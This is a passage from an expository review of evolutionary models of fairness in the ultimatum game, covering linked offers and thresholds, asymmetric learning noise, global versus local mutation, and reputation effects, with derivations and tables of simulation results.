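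The form of the mutation matters as well as its strength. *Empathy Emerges Spontaneously in the Ultimatum Game* (Iranzo, Floría and colleagues, 2012) summarises a study by Seymour of separate proposer and responder populations. In that study, even very weak random noise seemed enough to bring offers down to the subgame-perfect outcome when it acted equally on all strategies, but noise that differed between proposers and responders could leave offers at a different level.

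### Players who demand what they offer

If lenient players undermine fairness, removing them should preserve it, even though rejecting still costs as much as before. This happens in the minigame, where a population of only fair and selfish players has a stable fair state. The equivalent step in the continuous game is to require p = q, so that each player has a single number y that is both the amount they offer and the least they accept. Iranzo and colleagues call such players empathic because they offer what they would be willing to accept themselves.

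In a population with two values, a and a higher one b, the two groups play exactly like the selfish and fair types of a minigame with low offer a and high offer b. The higher value therefore spreads if its share of the population exceeds b, whatever a is.

The result favours higher values up to one half. If a = 0.2 and b = 0.25, players with 0.25 take over once they exceed 25 percent of the population, whereas players with 0.2 need more than 75 percent. Random variation will cross the lower threshold far more often, so the population moves to the higher value. If a = 0.55 and b = 0.6, the higher value needs 60 percent and the lower one 40 percent, so the population moves to the lower value.

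A lone mutant does worse than the residents in either direction, because every common value is a strict Nash equilibrium. Standard adaptive dynamics therefore does not move at all, and Page and Nowak again need a population with some variety. With values spread evenly over a range of width ε around an average y, a player who raises their value slightly above the average gains

(1 − 2y)/ε − 1/2

for each unit of the increase. As proposer they win over responders worth 1 − y each, and as responder they lose offers worth y each, which gives 1 − 2y. The 1/2 is the extra they pay to the half of the population that would have accepted anyway. The expression is zero at y = 1/2 − ε/4, or 0.4975 for ε = 0.01. In the simulation with 100 players, the average does settle close to one half and fluctuates around it.

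This expression is the sum of the two pressures in the full game at p = q, which are (1 − p)/ε − 1/2 on the offer and −q/ε on the threshold. When offers and thresholds can change independently, thresholds fall and offers then fall too. When they are tied together, the proposer's gain of 1 − y from a higher value outweighs the responder's loss of y until the split is even. The cost of rejecting is the same, but a player can avoid it only by also making offers that others refuse.

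### Whether the assumption is justified

Page and Nowak defend p = q as a simple way to predict what a stranger will accept. A proposer who knows nothing about the responder may assume that the responder has the same threshold, in which case the best offer is that threshold. This is reasonable for a first encounter but less convincing for players who learn from results, since a proposer who sees which offers succeed has better evidence than introspection. The argument also explains only why someone with a high threshold would make high offers. It does not rule out a player who keeps the high offer but lowers their threshold, as the lenient player does.

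The link between a player's offer and threshold need not hold for everybody. Page and Nowak report that evolution also leads to fairness when only a small fraction of players offer their own threshold, though they leave the analysis to a later paper. Their equations suggest why. Players whose offers vary independently come to offer just above nearly all the thresholds, so responders rarely reject them and pressure on the thresholds is weak. The linked players' offers fall among the thresholds, where a more demanding player gains more as proposer than they lose as responder, as long as the common value is below one half. A small linked group can then have more influence on the thresholds than a large independent one, if its members are assigned at random and selection cannot remove the link.

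If selection can act on the link between offers and thresholds, it strongly favours breaking it. Two linked players with even slightly different values make only one of their two possible deals, because the more demanding player refuses the other's offer. Linked players spread narrowly around one half therefore earn about 0.5 each, half of what is available. A player in the middle of that range who kept the same offer but accepted everything would earn 0.75. Iranzo and colleagues let offers and thresholds evolve independently and find that the two end up close together at a fairly generous level only when each player meets a small part of the population. In well-mixed populations, both averages fall towards zero.

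Experiments also count against a strict link between offers and acceptance thresholds (p = q). Schank and Miller (2026), in *Evolution and the ultimatum game: An agent-based model*, point out that people typically offer well above the minimum that responders would accept. This contradicts p = q, but it might be consistent with a weaker link in which demanding people tend to be more generous. In a well-mixed population, fairness in the model depends almost entirely on assuming p = q, so the model is more useful for testing why fairness decays than for explaining why people are fair.

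### Responders who never prefer a smaller offer

*Rational Constraints and the Evolution of Fairness in the Ultimatum Game* (Tomlin, 2015) restricts only the responder. Each simulated player has a probability of making each of eleven offers, from 0 to 100 percent of the sum in steps of 10, and a probability of accepting each of them. In one set of simulations, the acceptance probabilities are independent, so a player may accept 10 percent and refuse 40. In the other, a player must be at least as likely to accept a larger offer as a smaller one. Neither set constrains a player's offers based on what the same player accepts.

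Tomlin ran 1,000 populations in each condition for 500,000 generations, with reproduction in proportion to earnings. With independent probabilities, the most common offer was 10 percent, the smallest possible offer above zero. With the ordering rule, it was 30 or 40 percent, depending on population size, and players in larger populations offered somewhat less. In populations of 100 it was 30 percent, even when every player began by offering 10 percent and accepting anything above zero. It was also 30 percent when each player kept to one role. Mutation rates between 0.01 and 0.4 made little difference.

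A player who accepts every offer satisfies the ordering rule, so the rule does not exclude lenient players. It probably works by affecting which responders random change produces. When Tomlin let players reproduce regardless of earnings, independent acceptance rates averaged about 50 percent for every offer. Under the ordering rule, they rose steadily from 7 percent for an offer of zero to about 90 percent for the whole sum. Against responders with these rising rates, an offer of 40 or 50 percent earns the proposer about 0.25 on average, while an offer of 10 percent earns only about 0.15. If responders instead accept every offer half the time, lower offers always earn more. A similar effect may explain why threshold responders led to higher offers than unrestricted ones in Vanderschraaf's populations.

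Once proposers have moved away from low offers, there is little selection on how responders treat them. Tomlin notes that acceptance of low offers drifted upwards without strong selection, as expected from the rate lm when m is small. Mutation keeps working against this drift. When a mutation would raise the probability of accepting the whole sum above one, Tomlin's program scales down the player's acceptance rates, including those for small offers. A mutation that makes a player more willing to accept large offers can therefore make the player more likely to refuse small ones.

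That would make Tomlin's result similar to that of Gale and colleagues' model, where, according to Akdeniz and van Veelen, bias in the mutations drives the fair outcome. The ordering rule is reasonable, since few people would accept 10 percent of a sum and reject 40 percent. But how mutation redraws acceptance rates under the rule is a much more specific assumption, and a different scheme that also respected the ordering might produce fewer rejecters and lower offers.

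## When random errors keep rejecters in the population

A fair population stops decaying if random errors create new rejecters as fast as selection removes the old ones. A responder who switches strategy by mistake may start refusing low offers. When low offers are rare, this mistake barely lowers the responder's payoff, so selection is slow to correct it. A proposer who errs usually loses far more. Gale and colleagues argue that responders will therefore make more errors than proposers, and that this difference can keep fair offers stable.

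The errors in their model happen during learning. Players have many games to attend to, and when they review their strategy for the ultimatum game, some of them mistake it for a different game and pick up a strategy that belongs there. Let δₚ be the share of proposers who make this mistake and δᵣ the share of responders who do. Erring proposers make offer i with probability θᵢ, and erring responders adopt threshold j with probability ψⱼ. If xᵢ is the share of proposers who offer i and yⱼ the share of responders with threshold j, the replicator equations become

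dxᵢ/dt = (1 − δₚ) xᵢ(πᵢ − π̄) + δₚ(θᵢ − xᵢ)

dyⱼ/dt = (1 − δᵣ) yⱼ(πⱼ − π̄) + δᵣ(ψⱼ − yⱼ),

where π̄ is the average payoff in the population concerned. The first term is selection, as before. The second moves every share towards its frequency among the erring players. Gale and colleagues usually spread errors evenly over all 40 strategies, so noise adds to any strategy that fewer than one player in 40 uses and takes from any strategy that more players use.

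### Forty possible offers

Without noise, a population that starts with all 40 offers and thresholds equally common settles on an offer of 9, or 22.5 percent of the pie. Gale and colleagues do not rely on this result. Low proposers nearly die out along the way, and the selection against rejecters nearly disappears with them, so fairness might survive only because the equation lets strategies approach extinction. Noise keeps every strategy present, including proposers who test whether responders will refuse. The table shows the most common offer in the long run at different noise levels.

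| Responder noise | Proposer noise 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 7 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| **1%** | 2 | 7 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| **0.1%** | 1 | 3 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| **0.01%** | 1 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 9 |
| **none** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 |

The ratio of the responders' noise level to the proposers' affects the offer much more than the size of either. When the two levels are equal, the offer is 7 whether the level is one in ten or one in ten thousand. The offer is 9 if responders err ten times as often as proposers, and 2 or 3 if they err a tenth as often.

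In every case almost all proposers make the same offer, and responders reject almost nothing. The responders' thresholds remain spread out between 1 and the common offer. An offer of 9 survives because enough responders would refuse 8. By the formula for the critical share, one in 32 is enough, since a proposer who cuts the offer from 9 to 8 gains 1 if the responder accepts and loses 31 if the responder refuses.

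The result for equal noise depends on the form of the equation. Binmore and Samuelson earlier used a version that divides each growth rate by the average payoff in the population. In that version, equal noise leads to the subgame-perfect offer, and responders must be noisier than proposers to sustain an offer of 9. Responders earn very little when offers are low, so dividing by their average payoff speeds up their learning and makes their errors matter less.

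Fairness can last a while even where it eventually fails. Gale and colleagues recorded the most common offer when the shares of proposers first seemed to stop changing. In most cases it was 9, after each player had reviewed their strategy roughly 12 to 15 times. Where proposers were very noisy and responders less so, it was 7, after about 70 reviews, but these populations later fell to an offer of 1 or 2. An experiment of a few dozen rounds might therefore observe only a temporary state.

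### Noise that depends on the stakes

So far the difference in noise is an assumption. Gale and colleagues also derive it from the payoffs by letting each population's noise depend on how much its choice of strategy matters. Let D be the difference between the best and the worst expected payoff available to a population. Its noise level is then

δ = ab/(a + D),

where b is the noise when nothing is at stake and a controls how quickly errors decline as the stakes rise.

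Suppose that a = 1, b = 0.1 and the common offer is 9. A proposer can earn between 0 and about 31, so proposer noise is 0.1/32, or about 0.003. A responder can earn 9, or nothing by demanding more, so responder noise is 0.1/10 = 0.01. If offers fell to 1, responders would have only 1 unit at stake, and by the same formula they would err about 20 times as often as proposers. Gale and colleagues tried 16 combinations of a and b, with a between 0.01 and 10 and b between 0.001 and 1, and the long-run offer was 9 every time.

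They then ran the model from 1,600 different starting points, each with all proposers making one offer and all responders holding one threshold. For most of these, the responders' initial threshold determined the final offer. A threshold of 4 led to an offer of 4, and a threshold of 9 led to an offer of 9. Higher thresholds usually led to an offer of 10, though very high ones led to lower offers when proposers also started low.

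If all responders start out accepting an offer of 1, the population stays at 1, even though its responders are then very noisy. Their errors are spread over 40 thresholds, so hardly any of them would refuse 1 and accept 2, and a proposer gains almost nothing by raising the offer by one unit. This kind of noise can preserve demanding responders but does not create them in a population that starts without them. Gale and colleagues reply that people bring norms to the game from everyday bargaining, where power is usually more evenly divided, so a start above 20 percent is the relevant one. That is plausible, but it leaves part of the explanation to everyday bargaining.

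The final offer also falls when more errors are near zero and rises when more are at somewhat higher thresholds. Errors that favour an even split have almost no effect, even when Gale and colleagues let up to 95 percent of erring players choose 20. A responder who demands 20 when everyone offers 9 earns nothing, so selection quickly removes this threshold. Noise has a lasting effect only on thresholds at or below the common offer, because responders with those thresholds all earn nearly the same.

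### The balance in the minigame

The minigame of Gale and colleagues, with payoffs of 2 each for a high offer and 3 and 1 for an accepted low one, shows how the balance works. Erring players choose either of their two options half the time. With m for the share of low proposers and r for the share of rejecters, and with noise small enough to ignore the factors 1 − δ,

dm/dt = −m(1 − m)(3r − 1) + δₚ(1/2 − m)

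dr/dt = −r(1 − r)m + δᵣ(1/2 − r).

The selection terms are the earlier equations rewritten for the shares of low proposers and rejecters, with a critical share of one third. Noise pushes both groups' shares towards one half.

In a fair state, m is close to zero. Setting both rates to zero then gives m(3r − 1) = δₚ/2 and r(1 − r)m = δᵣ(1/2 − r). Eliminating m leaves a condition on the ratio of the noise levels:

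δᵣ/δₚ = r(1 − r) / [(3r − 1)(1 − 2r)].

For r between one third and one half, the right-hand side has a minimum of 3 + 2√2, or about 5.83, at r = √2 − 1, or about 41 percent. If responders are less than 5.83 times as noisy as proposers, no share of rejecters balances the equations near the fair end, and the population goes to the selfish state. Above that ratio there are two solutions, which for a ratio of 10 are 36 and 47 percent rejecters.

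The state with the higher share of rejecters is stable. With δₚ = 0.001 and δᵣ = 0.01, about 0.12 percent of proposers in that state offer low at any time. Selection against rejecters lowers their share by about 0.03 percentage points per unit of time, and errors raise it by the same amount. The state with 36 percent rejecters is a tipping point. Below it, low offers last longer, selection removes rejecters faster than errors replace them, and their share drops below one third. The selfish state is also stable, so a high noise ratio allows fairness but does not guarantee it.

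If noise depends on the stakes, there is no need to assume a high ratio. As low offers become rare, a responder's choice has less effect on their payoff, while a proposer still has something to lose. Gale and colleagues prove that if a is small enough, a stable fair state exists, and that its share of rejecters approaches one half as a shrinks.

### When the payoffs or the errors change

If the low offer pays the proposer 5 instead of 3, fairness fails at every noise ratio, because a proposer does better to offer low unless at least 60 percent of responders reject, and errors never raise the share of rejecters above one half. Gale and colleagues point out that fairness could still survive if erring responders mostly rejected. If they rejected 80 percent of the time, for instance, the equations above, adjusted for the new payoffs, would have a stable fair state once responders were a little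 over twice as noisy as proposers.

The example exaggerates the danger for the ultimatum game itself. Payoffs of 5 and 1 add up to 6, and payoffs of 2 and 2 to 4, so the players are no longer dividing a fixed sum. With a fixed sum, the critical share is always below h, and a high offer of one half or less can always survive if responders are noisy enough. How noisy they must be varies a great deal. Repeating the derivation for general offers h and l gives

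δᵣ/δₚ = l r(1 − r) / [(1 − l)(r − c)(1 − 2r)],

where c is the critical share. The smallest value of the right-hand side is the noise ratio that a fair state requires. These figures are an extension of the published calculation, and they assume that erring responders reject half the time.

| High offer h | Low offer l | Critical share | Noise ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.17 | 2.6 |
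| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 5.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.44 | 17.9 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 1.9 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.33 | 1.9 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.3 |

An even split is hard to protect against very low offers because its critical share of rejecters is close to one half, where errors no longer add rejecters. To protect an offer of 0.4, responders need to be only about twice as noisy as proposers. An offer of 0.2 can be protected even if responders are less noisy than proposers, which probably helps to explain why equal noise still sustains an offer of 7 out of 40 in the full game.

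Gale and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain why fairness does not appear everywhere. In the Best Shot game, one of two players must pay for a public good, and the first mover can leave the cost to the second. The first mover pays only if about 89 percent of second movers would refuse to pay. Random errors that favor neither choice cannot maintain a share that high, and experimental results come close to the subgame-perfect outcome.

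The exact learning rule matters less. Gale and colleagues expect a similar result wherever strategies grow smoothly with their payoff advantage, so that a tiny disadvantage causes only a slow decline. If responders switched to the best reply at once, however small the gain, every rejecter would disappear as soon as one low offer was made.

### From two offers to forty

The minigame's explanation seems to fail when applied directly to the full game. In the minigame, errors push the share of rejecters up towards one half. In the full game, which has 40 thresholds, they push the share of responders at each threshold towards 1/40, or 2.5 percent. If nobody demands more than 9, offers of 9 can persist only when at least 1/32 of responders, or 3.1 percent, have a threshold of exactly 9. Errors should therefore push this share below that level.

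The solution comes from *Evolutionary Models of the Ultimatum Game* (van Schoor, 2025), the dissertation that contains the analysis of embedded minigames described earlier. If nearly everyone offers 9, responders who demand more earn almost nothing, and selection removes them quickly. The rest have thresholds from 1 to 9, and errors push the share at each threshold towards 1/9, or 11 percent, well above the 3.1 percent required. In a simulation with proposer noise of 0.01 and responder noise of 0.1, van Schoor finds that 10.5 percent of responders demand exactly 9.

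The same reasoning shows that errors alone can explain moderately generous offers much more easily than even splits. For a common offer e out of 40, the share of responders who must demand e is 1/(41 − e), and errors push that share towards 1/e. At e = 7, these are 2.9 and 14 percent, so errors can easily produce the required share. At e = 20, they are 4.8 and 5 percent, so responders would have to be extremely noisy. At e = 21, the required share exceeds 1/e, so evenly spread errors cannot sustain the offer.

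Van Schoor is more sceptical about applying the result to people. The replicator equation describes whole populations, and van Schoor derives it from a model of individuals who imitate successful peers. In that model, the assumed difference in noise raises the responders' error rate twice over, which van Schoor considers unreasonable. The fair state is also fragile in finite populations, where chance can push the share of rejecters past the tipping point. On this view, responders may learn too slowly for us to expect to observe the subgame-perfect outcome, but we should not expect a permanently stable fair state either.

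### Chance in a finite population

In *Evolution of fairness in the one-shot anonymous Ultimatum Game* (2013), Rand, Tarnita and colleagues make randomness central to their explanation of fairness. They simulate 100 players, each with an offer p and an acceptance threshold q between 0 and 1. In every generation, each player plays all the others in both roles and receives an average payoff π. One player dies at random, and another reproduces with probability proportional to exp(kπ), where k is the selection strength. A player who earns 0.5 more than another is about 1.6 times as likely to reproduce at k = 1, but only about 1.05 times as likely at k = 0.1. With probability u, the newcomer is a global mutant, whose p and q are drawn at random from the whole range.

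In simulations of 100 million generations each, average offers and thresholds stay close to zero under very strong selection. As selection weakens, both rise towards one half, with thresholds below offers at all intermediate strengths. For mutation rates of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, Rand and colleagues find selection strengths at which the average offer lies between 0.3 and 0.5 and the average threshold between 0.2 and 0.35, the ranges seen in most experiments. A higher mutation rate requires stronger selection to give the same averages.

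They also calculate which strategy is the most common when selection is extremely weak. Let n be the population size times the mutation rate. The frequency of a strategy (p, q) exceeds the average in proportion to

I − (2 + n)p² − (1 + n/2)q² + (1 + n)p + q − 1/2,

where I is 1 if the player would accept their own offer and 0 otherwise. If n is at most 1, the maximum is at p = q = 1/3. If n is larger, it is at p = (1 + n)/(4 + 2n) and q = 1/(2 + n). With 100 players and a mutation rate of 0.02, that is an offer of 0.375 and a threshold of 0.25. With a mutation rate of 0.1, it is 0.46 and 0.08.

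When mutation is frequent, many strategies are present at once, and the best strategy earns the most against a random opponent. An offer p is accepted with probability p and leaves the proposer 1 − p, so the best offer is one half, and the best acceptance threshold is zero. When mutation is rare, at most two strategies compete at a time, and a strategy succeeds by earning more than its rival. If two players each demand as much as they offer, the one with the higher value earns more as long as that value is below one half, as in the contests between fair and selfish types. A higher value beats more rivals by a smaller margin, and the two effects balance at one third.

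Under such weak selection, all strategies are nearly equally common. Rand and colleagues consider the objection that weak selection lets random drift move the averages towards the middle. They answer that if selection favoured selfishness, the selfish strategy would still be the most common, but in their simulations this happens only when selection is strong.

### The objection to global mutation

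Akdeniz and van Veelen argue that mutation is mostly responsible for the fairness in both models. A global mutant's offer and threshold each average one half, whatever its parent did. If selection has brought the population's offers and thresholds down to 0.1, the typical mutant is far more generous and more demanding than the players around it, so mutation keeps pushing both averages up. They see no reason to treat this as an explanation of fairness, because it follows from how the modeller draws the mutants.

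To test this, they replace global with local mutation in their version of the model of Rand and colleagues, so that a mutant's offer or threshold differs from its parent's by a random amount of at most 0.1 in either direction. If the parent's value is between 0.1 and 0.9, the mutant's is as likely to be lower as higher. Average offers and thresholds are lower than with global mutation, and selection must be considerably weaker for them to reach the levels seen in experiments. At selection strengths of 1 and 10, they stay below those levels even if every newborn is a mutant.

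Under local mutation, the difference in costs between the roles does have some effect. When selection is strong, average offers stay clearly above average thresholds, because proposers gain from offering enough to satisfy the more demanding responders. With global mutation at a rate of 0.1, this gap is not visible, because thresholds are so scattered that offering slightly more hardly changes the chance of acceptance.

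Rand and colleagues had run their own check with local mutants and reported that average offers still exceeded average thresholds, with both above zero (p > q > 0), over a wide range of settings. Akdeniz and van Veelen find the same ordering in their simulations and dispute mainly how large the averages are and what produces them. Mutation in the earlier check was also still slightly biased towards the middle. Under its formula, a parent with an offer of 0.2 has mutants whose offers average about 0.21.

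Akdeniz and van Veelen also rerun the model of Gale and colleagues with local mutation, which moves at most two steps on a scale of 50 offers. They again find that reaching the same offers takes much higher mutation rates, and they illustrate the model with a rate of 0.15 for global mutation and 0.75 for local. However, these reruns use the same rate for proposers and responders, whereas Gale and colleagues rely mainly on responders being noisier. The reruns weaken the result for equal noise but don't show how much fairness unequal local noise could sustain.

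Akdeniz and van Veelen also suggest that Gale and colleagues overlooked that several stable states can exist at the same noise level. With global mutation at a rate of 0.05, they find that populations settle on offers of 15, 17 or 19 percent of the sum, depending on where they start. But the 1,600 runs from different starting points had already shown that the final offer can depend on the initial one.

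The fair state in the minigame depends on how errors are biased. It exists because erring responders reject half the time, which is more than the critical share of one third. If they rejected only 30 percent of the time, errors would pull the share of rejecters below the critical level, and no noise ratio could sustain the fair state. Whether a rejection rate of one half is reasonable depends on where errors come from. People who carry over habits from other kinds of bargaining might well reject often, but then those habits explain the rejections, and noise is only the way they enter the model.

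### What very weak selection implies

Local mutation can still match the average offers and thresholds in experiments if selection is weak enough. Akdeniz and van Veelen consider this match uninformative. With no selection, offers and thresholds wander over the whole range and average one half, its midpoint. With very strong selection, they stay near zero. Adjusting the strength of selection between these extremes will therefore produce almost any average below one half, whatever the mechanism.

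Averages over millions of generations also don't show what the population looks like at any one time. With selection strength and mutation rate both at 0.001, nearly all players have the same strategy most of the time, and that strategy wanders between 0 and 1. If each moment represents a society, people within a society should behave almost identically, and societies should differ widely. Experiments show much more variation within populations and much less between them.

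Offers and thresholds also move almost independently in these simulations. The average threshold is above the average offer almost as often as below it, and offers are only slightly higher in the long-run averages. Frequent global mutation keeps the population steady, but its strategies are then always spread almost evenly over the whole range, which does not resemble human behaviour either. With frequent local mutation, the population wanders again.

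Akdeniz and van Veelen draw a further conclusion that applies to any model in which errors are the only source of rejecters. If rejecting never brings a benefit, a lower threshold always does at least as well as a higher one, so the lowest thresholds should be the most common. This seems to conflict with the finding of Rand and colleagues that the most common strategy can have a threshold of one third. Their weak-selection formula resolves the conflict. Averaged over all possible offers, it becomes

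(1 + n/2)(1/3 − q²),

which is largest at q = 0. The most common combination of offer and threshold is (1/3, 1/3) when mutation is rare, but the most common threshold taken alone is still zero, because players with low thresholds are spread over many different offers. Both papers are right about what they measure, and a fair combination can be the most frequent one without selection favouring higher thresholds in general.

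Errors in choosing lead to a similar prediction. In a *quantal response equilibrium*, introduced by McKelvey and Palfrey in 1995, players choose better options more often but not always. Akdeniz and van Veelen apply it to selfish players. A responder offered x accepts with probability 1/(1 + exp(−λx)), where λ measures how precisely players respond to money, so an offer of zero is accepted half the time. For λ up to 2, a selfish proposer does best to offer nothing. As λ rises further, the best offer first increases and then falls towards zero, never exceeding about 22 percent of the sum. When responders choose thresholds instead, higher thresholds are again always rarer than lower ones, but people's thresholds do not follow this pattern.

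Van Schoor cites the 2023 version of Akdeniz and van Veelen's paper and agrees with them that a model of human behaviour needs some circumstance in which rejecting raises a responder's payoff. Akdeniz and van Veelen propose that a responder known to reject low offers receives better ones.

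## When proposers can learn who accepts low offers

Nowak and colleagues gave rejection a benefit by letting proposers in the minigame sometimes find out that a responder accepts low offers. Proposers who would otherwise make high offers then offer that responder less. Unlike in repeated bargaining with one partner, the same two players need not meet twice, as long as later proposers can learn about a responder's past behaviour.

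Let a be the average amount by which high proposers reduce their offers to responders who accept low offers (acceptors). A high proposer then gives rejecters h and acceptors h − a on average. For example, if h = 0.5 and high proposers cut the offer to l = 0.1 for one acceptor in eight, then a = 0.05. Low proposers behave as before. Each cell below gives the proposer's payoff and then the responder's.

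| | Responder accepts low offers | Responder rejects low offers |
|---|---|---|
| **High proposer** | 1 − h + a, h − a | 1 − h, h |
| **Low proposer** | 1 − l, l | 0, 0 |

Adding up the two roles gives the payoff table of Nowak and colleagues. If m is the share of proposers who offer low, an acceptor earns (1 − m)(h − a) + ml as responder and a rejecter earns (1 − m)h. The rejecter earns more when a(1 − m) > lm, which is the same as

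m < a/(a + l).

For l = 0.1 and a = 0.05, rejecters earn more than acceptors as long as fewer than one third of proposers make low offers. For a = 0.01, the limit is about 9 percent.

The log of the ratio of lenient to fair players, which grew at the rate lm without information, now grows at lm − a(1 − m). If 1 percent of proposers offer 0.1, lenient players gain 0.001 per generation on fair ones without information, but lose 0.0485 when a = 0.05. A reduction of about a thousandth of the sum would cancel their advantage, so even unreliable information can matter, at least in a large population.

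Proposers' incentives change much less. Proposers now earn a little more from a high offer to an acceptor, so the critical share of rejecters falls to (h − l − a)/(1 − l − a). With the same offers and a = 0.05, it falls from 44 to 41 percent.

### No information, some information, full information

The outcome depends on whether a is zero, between zero and h − l, or equal to h − l. When a equals h − l, high proposers recognise every acceptor and offer them only l.

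| | a = 0 | a between 0 and h − l | a = h − l |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fair against lenient** | equal payoffs, neutral drift | fair wins | fair wins |
| **Selfish against lenient** | selfish wins | selfish wins | equal payoffs, neutral drift |
| **Fair against selfish** | fair wins from a share above h | fair wins from a share above h − a | fair wins from a share above l |
| **Long run, all types present** | selfish | selfish or fair, depending on the start | fair |

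Full information reverses the outcome of the original game. Selfish and lenient players both offer l to acceptors, so they treat each other identically and their shares drift. Whenever a few rejecters appear, lenient players make successful offers to them and selfish players do not, so the lenient share rises. A fair newcomer receives h from lenient players and nothing from selfish ones, while the residents always receive l. The fair type therefore takes over once the lenient share exceeds l/h, which is 20 percent when h is 0.5 and l is 0.1.

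With partial information, the selfish population is still stable, because nobody in it makes high offers and so a reputation for rejecting low ones brings no benefit. A fair population is now stable too, because a mutant that accepts low offers receives less than the residents.

How many rejecters a population needs at the start depends on how many proposers offer low. If offers and thresholds are statistically independent, the quantity

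a ln m + l ln(1 − m) − (h − l − a) ln r − (1 − h) ln(1 − r)

stays constant as the shares of low proposers m and rejecters r change. Its value at the point where both shares are in balance marks the boundary between the two basins of attraction. The figures below follow from this formula for h = 0.5 and l = 0.1. They are a worked example and not a published result.

| Low proposers at the start | Rejecters needed if a = 0.01 | Rejecters needed if a = 0.05 |
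|---|---|---|
| 1% | 35% | 17% |
| 10% | 44% | 29% |
| 50% | 59% | 48% |
| 90% | 75% | 69% |

In the first row, a population can reach the fair state starting with far fewer rejecters than the critical share. Low offers earn more at first and begin to spread, but rejecters spread too and pass the critical share while low proposers are still rare. In the last row, even a large majority of rejecters may not be enough, because they lose l by rejecting in nine games out of ten.

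### Does chance favour the fair state?

When only fair and selfish players are present, Nowak and colleagues put the boundary at a selfish share of 1 − h + a. The fair type is risk-dominant if h is below 1/2 + a, so an even split now has a slight advantage over selfishness, whereas it had none without information. They conclude that random fluctuations will favour the fair strategy in the long run for any a between 0 and h − l.

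That conclusion is probably too strong for small values of a, because it is based on a direct comparison of the fair and selfish types. A fair population can also break down in two steps, when lenient players replace the fair ones by chance and selfish players then invade.

The chances of a takeover can be estimated for a population of 100 in which mutants are rare and a player's chance of reproducing is proportional to the exponential of the payoffs in the table. With h = 0.5, l = 0.1 and a = 0.05, a lenient mutant takes over a fair population about once in 3,000 attempts. A spiteful mutant takes over a selfish population only about once in 90,000 attempts, after which fair players can invade easily, and a fair mutant takes over a selfish population directly about once in 550,000. The population would therefore spend most of its time selfish. With a = 0.1 it would spend more time fair than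 selfish, because a lenient mutant takes over a fair population only about once in 230,000 attempts, while a fair mutant takes over a selfish one about once in 66,000. A tiny reduction makes fairness stable in an infinite population, but in a small one the reduction has to be large enough to outweigh chance.

### Reputation in the general punishment game

Sigmund and colleagues add the same effect to their game of gifts and fines. A cooperator withholds the gift from a non-punisher with probability µ, and a defector gives to a punisher with probability ν. Each is the chance that the proposer both learns the other player's type and acts on it. In the ultimatum game, a = µ(h − l), so with offers of 0.5 and 0.1, a = 0.01 means that proposers exploit one acceptor in forty.

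A *bifurcation* is a sudden change in a system's behaviour as a parameter passes some value, and this model has one at µ = 0. For any positive µ, the line of resting points between all-fair and all-lenient disappears and all-fair becomes an attractor. Another line of resting points runs through the interior, where all four types are present. These points are unstable and separate the populations that end up fair from those that end up selfish. As µ approaches zero, the unstable points all move towards the point on the old line where rejecters make up the critical share.

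In the earlier numerical example from Sigmund and colleagues, cooperative punishers had to start at more than two thirds of the population to beat the selfish type. If the gift is worth 3 and µ = ν = 0.1, this threshold falls to about 56 percent in their equations, and punishers earn more than non-punishers as long as fewer than one third of players are defectors.

The second probability, ν, could make the selfish population unstable in the ultimatum game if it were high enough. A rejecter who meets a low proposer receives νh on average, while an acceptor receives l. If ν exceeds l/h, rejecting earns more than accepting even when every proposer offers low. With offers of 0.5 and 0.1, low proposers would have to recognise more than one in five rejecters and offer them the high amount. Sigmund and colleagues consider only small values of ν, for which the selfish population remains stable.

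Sigmund and colleagues infer that reputation supports cooperation much better when players punish those who don't give than when they reward those who do. With rewards, selfish players who meet a known rewarder have reason to give, so rewarding spreads. Giving spreads next, then givers stop rewarding, and finally they stop giving. Depending on the starting point, the population either spirals towards a mixture of all four types or stays near one type for longer and longer periods before jumping to the next. Small random shocks move it back and forth between these two patterns, so it never settles.

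### Simulations with free offers and thresholds

In the full game of Nowak and colleagues, offers and thresholds can take any value, and proposers learn from actual games what responders accept. As in Page and Nowak's simulations, 100 players reproduce in proportion to payoff with small mutations, and each again plays about 50 rounds in each role per generation. A fraction w of all players learns of each accepted offer. A proposer offers their own p or the lowest amount they know the responder has accepted, whichever is smaller. One time in ten, a proposer tests the responder with an offer up to 0.1 below p.

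As w rises from zero, offers and acceptance thresholds, averaged over 100,000 generations, increase from near zero towards one half, with thresholds slightly below offers. More rounds per generation have the same effect.

A rough calculation shows why both numbers matter. Suppose that everybody offers p and a responder receives a test offer that is lower by d. Rejecting costs p − d now. Accepting means that a fraction w of later proposers will also offer d less, so over v further games as responder the expected loss is wvd. Rejecting pays if wvd > p − d, or

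p < d(1 + wv).

With 25 games still to play and a test offer 0.05 below the norm, w = 0.16 is enough to protect norms up to about 0.25, and w = 0.36 is enough to protect an even split. Large cuts are much easier to deter. If the norm is 0.5, refusing an offer of 0.1 is worthwhile when w is only 0.01, because each informed proposer would otherwise take away 0.4. Small cuts threaten a norm more because a responder gives up more by rejecting them and saves less in later games.

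The test offers are needed because if all proposers offered the same fair amount, nobody would learn who accepts less. They also cost the tester money. In a population where responders insist on half, a proposer who tests one time in ten loses about a tenth of their income as proposer, while everyone who learns the results benefits. Nowak and colleagues build testing in as a fixed rule, so players cannot evolve to stop testing and rely on others' tests.

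Van Schoor bases his model on this dependence on low offers. A responder can build a reputation for rejecting only if there are enough low offers to reject, so the amount of information should depend on what players do. In the minigame with a constant a, proposers would still know who the acceptors are even in an entirely fair population. If a is instead proportional to the share of low offers, say a = cm, rejecters do better when c(1 − m) > l. This means that each low offer accepted must reduce later offers by more than l in total, which is essentially the calculation above.

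Van Schoor distinguishes negative reputations, which hurt responders when proposers observe them, from positive ones, which help responders. The reduction a is the penalty for a negative reputation, and the reward for a positive one is the higher offer that a low proposer makes to a known rejecter. He finds that the two kinds of reputation complement each other and can lead to fairly equal splits and rejections of low offers. They can also explain how such a norm might begin in a society that lacks it, which earlier reputation models do not. This seems plausible, because rejections are frequent, and therefore easy to observe, where low offers are common.

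### Why the offers stop at one half

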